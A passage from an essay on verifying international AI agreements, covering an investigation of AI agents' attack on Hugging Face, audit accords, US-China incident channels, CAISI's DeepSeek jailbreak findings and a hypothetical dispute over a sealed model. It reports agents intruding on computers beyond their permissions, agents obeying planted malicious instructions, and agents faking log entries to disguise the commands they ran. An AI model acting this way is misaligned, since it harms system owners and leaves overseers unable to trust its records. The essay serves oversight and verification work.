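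They did secure one useful protection, the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without a description in the text. They wrote that it had not. An inspectorate that has to let a party black out secrets should insist on the right to make the same kind of statement.

OpenAI also supplied the evidence. It first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion, and later 1,196 found by a broader search for contact with the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, about 3% of the activity could still have been missing, at 95% confidence, because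 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The method is useful for inspectors because a party that wanted to hide an agent would have to remove it from both the transcripts and the message board.

Neither record could show what OpenAI had already deleted. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and OpenAI said that moving to a new server on 6 July had erased those messages. The move took place during a repair and before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is no sign of a cover-up. Still, an AI agreement should require developers to preserve such records from the first security alert.

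The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledged that Sol made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. An inspectorate would need to use a different developer's model and check a random sample by hand.

The report mostly described what the agents had done and why. One of the investigators gave her own view of the danger on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot and wrote that she was speaking only for herself. This is a sensible way to separate a finding from an opinion about policy. The Decoder reported that METR had already urged companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers conduct or review investigations of the worst ones.

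In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work there all year should notice more than visitors who stay for six days. Their independence will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without the company's permission.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single test method, and the companies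 are to develop the standards together.

Outside audits can improve an AI company's safety work, and an auditor may well find faults that the staff missed. But each company helps write the standards, hires its own auditor and receives the results, so a rival government would have no reason to believe the findings.

Companies and officials agreed at a meeting on 3 December that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance. The auditors could start a month before the standards exist, and a committee that meets early may have no final standards to compare the company with.

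The government's side also mixes roles. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton leads the task force and co-leads its working group on the accord with the national cyber director. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs its law enforcement committee, and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. Another committee is working on how companies should warn the government of hacks and other failures. Close cooperation could speed the response to an incident, but companies may report less candidly to a body that includes a potential prosecutor. The task force is considering mandatory reporting, which would reduce that problem but not remove it. It has 120 days from early October to make its recommendations.

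### What the United States and China have agreed

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold their first talks by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

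Such a channel depends on each side reporting on itself. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

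Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation. Inspectors could not check compliance without that definition.

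China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If that meant sending disputed findings to the Security Council, China and the United States could each veto any action against themselves.

### The American assessment of DeepSeek

In 2025, the US government measured a rival's AI models and judged them in the same announcement, and a dispute followed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers.

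CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

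In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoors and no evidence of data secretly leaving users' computers. He accused CAISI of presenting politics as science.

Hartford was right that the tests did not reveal spying, but CAISI had not claimed that they did, and a model without a backdoor can still have a 94% compliance rate. There are better objections to the method. Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders could not repeat them. The propaganda test covered only one government's narratives, so it could not show whether the American models repeated their own government's. CAISI also belonged to a department whose head wanted American companies to win.

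Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so China has the equivalent of its own share of the soil sample. It could repeat the jailbreak test and publish a different figure if CAISI was wrong. It could not do the same for the closed American models, because the companies keep their weights secret. An international inspectorate could have reported the 94% figure along with the jailbreak and settings used, and left governments to draw conclusions like Lutnick's.

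### A draft treaty that lets states act first

In 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power developers may use for training, track AI chips and ban some research.

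The draft provides for a technical body, challenge inspections and a dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a party raises its concern with the suspected party and informs the head of the technical body. These provisions resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft also allows "protective actions" when a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. These actions can extend to sabotage or an attack on computing hardware. They are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, unless there is too little time to try those first.

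MIRI's proposal would give members a right to use force to enforce the agreement, which the OPCW's treaty does not. MIRI's reason is that states may need to act quickly. If a forbidden training run could end in catastrophe within weeks, a state cannot wait nine years for a report, as the victims in Kafr Zita did. The argument is strong if that assumption holds. However, the right also lets the accuser judge whether its own evidence is credible, and a mistaken or dishonest accusation could start a war. The drafters could reduce this danger by requiring the accuser to submit its evidence to the technical body before it acts, and by giving inspectors a few days to examine the site whenever the threat allows.

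### Two evaluators agree, and the accused objects

Suppose an agreement requires developers to restrict access to any model that solves more than 20% of a secret set of hacking tasks. Inspectors seal a copy of a model in State B, and two evaluators from other countries score it at 31% and 33%, each with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. State B replies that someone trained the copy to hack after it left the data centre.

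The agreement between the evaluators does not answer this, because both could have tested the same altered copy. The inspectorate has to turn to other records:

| What State B might claim | Record to check | What could remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the copy after sealing | The hash both sides signed at the data centre, and the hash of the tested file | Nothing, if they match |
| Inspectors sealed the wrong model | The countersigned inventory, and chip records of what was running | Which model users received, if there are no chip records |
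| The harness supplied the answers | The harness's hash, the control tasks, and scores from each evaluator's own harness | A fault common to all the harnesses |
| Someone falsified the logs | The log hashes State B received each day | Whether the entries were true when the system made them |

If the hashes match, State B's claim fails. If they differ, the inspectorate should withdraw both scores. It can then open the encrypted reserve copy, check it against the signed hash and have both evaluators repeat the test. A new score of 32% would refute the claim that tampering explained the result, though the inspectorate would still have to find out how the first copy changed. A score of 12% would clear State B, and the inspectorate would have to explain a serious failure.

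The last row of the table raises a problem chemists never face, because the model itself might have falsified the log. Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. These were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, a hash taken at the end of the day would not reveal entries falsified before then, so a separate computer that the model cannot reach should record every command as it runs.

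Suppose the hashes match and the decision rule compares the lower end of each margin with the limit. The lower ends are 27% and 29%, so the model is over the limit. No state needs to vote on that finding, but the parties still have to decide whether to give State B 90 days to restrict access, suspend some of its rights or do nothing. They may reasonably be lenient if State B did not know what the model could do, or if a harsh penalty would drive it out of the agreement.

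The resolution should therefore cite the finding, and states should vote only on the response. State B's allies could then vote against a penalty without having to claim that the inspectors had tampered with the model.
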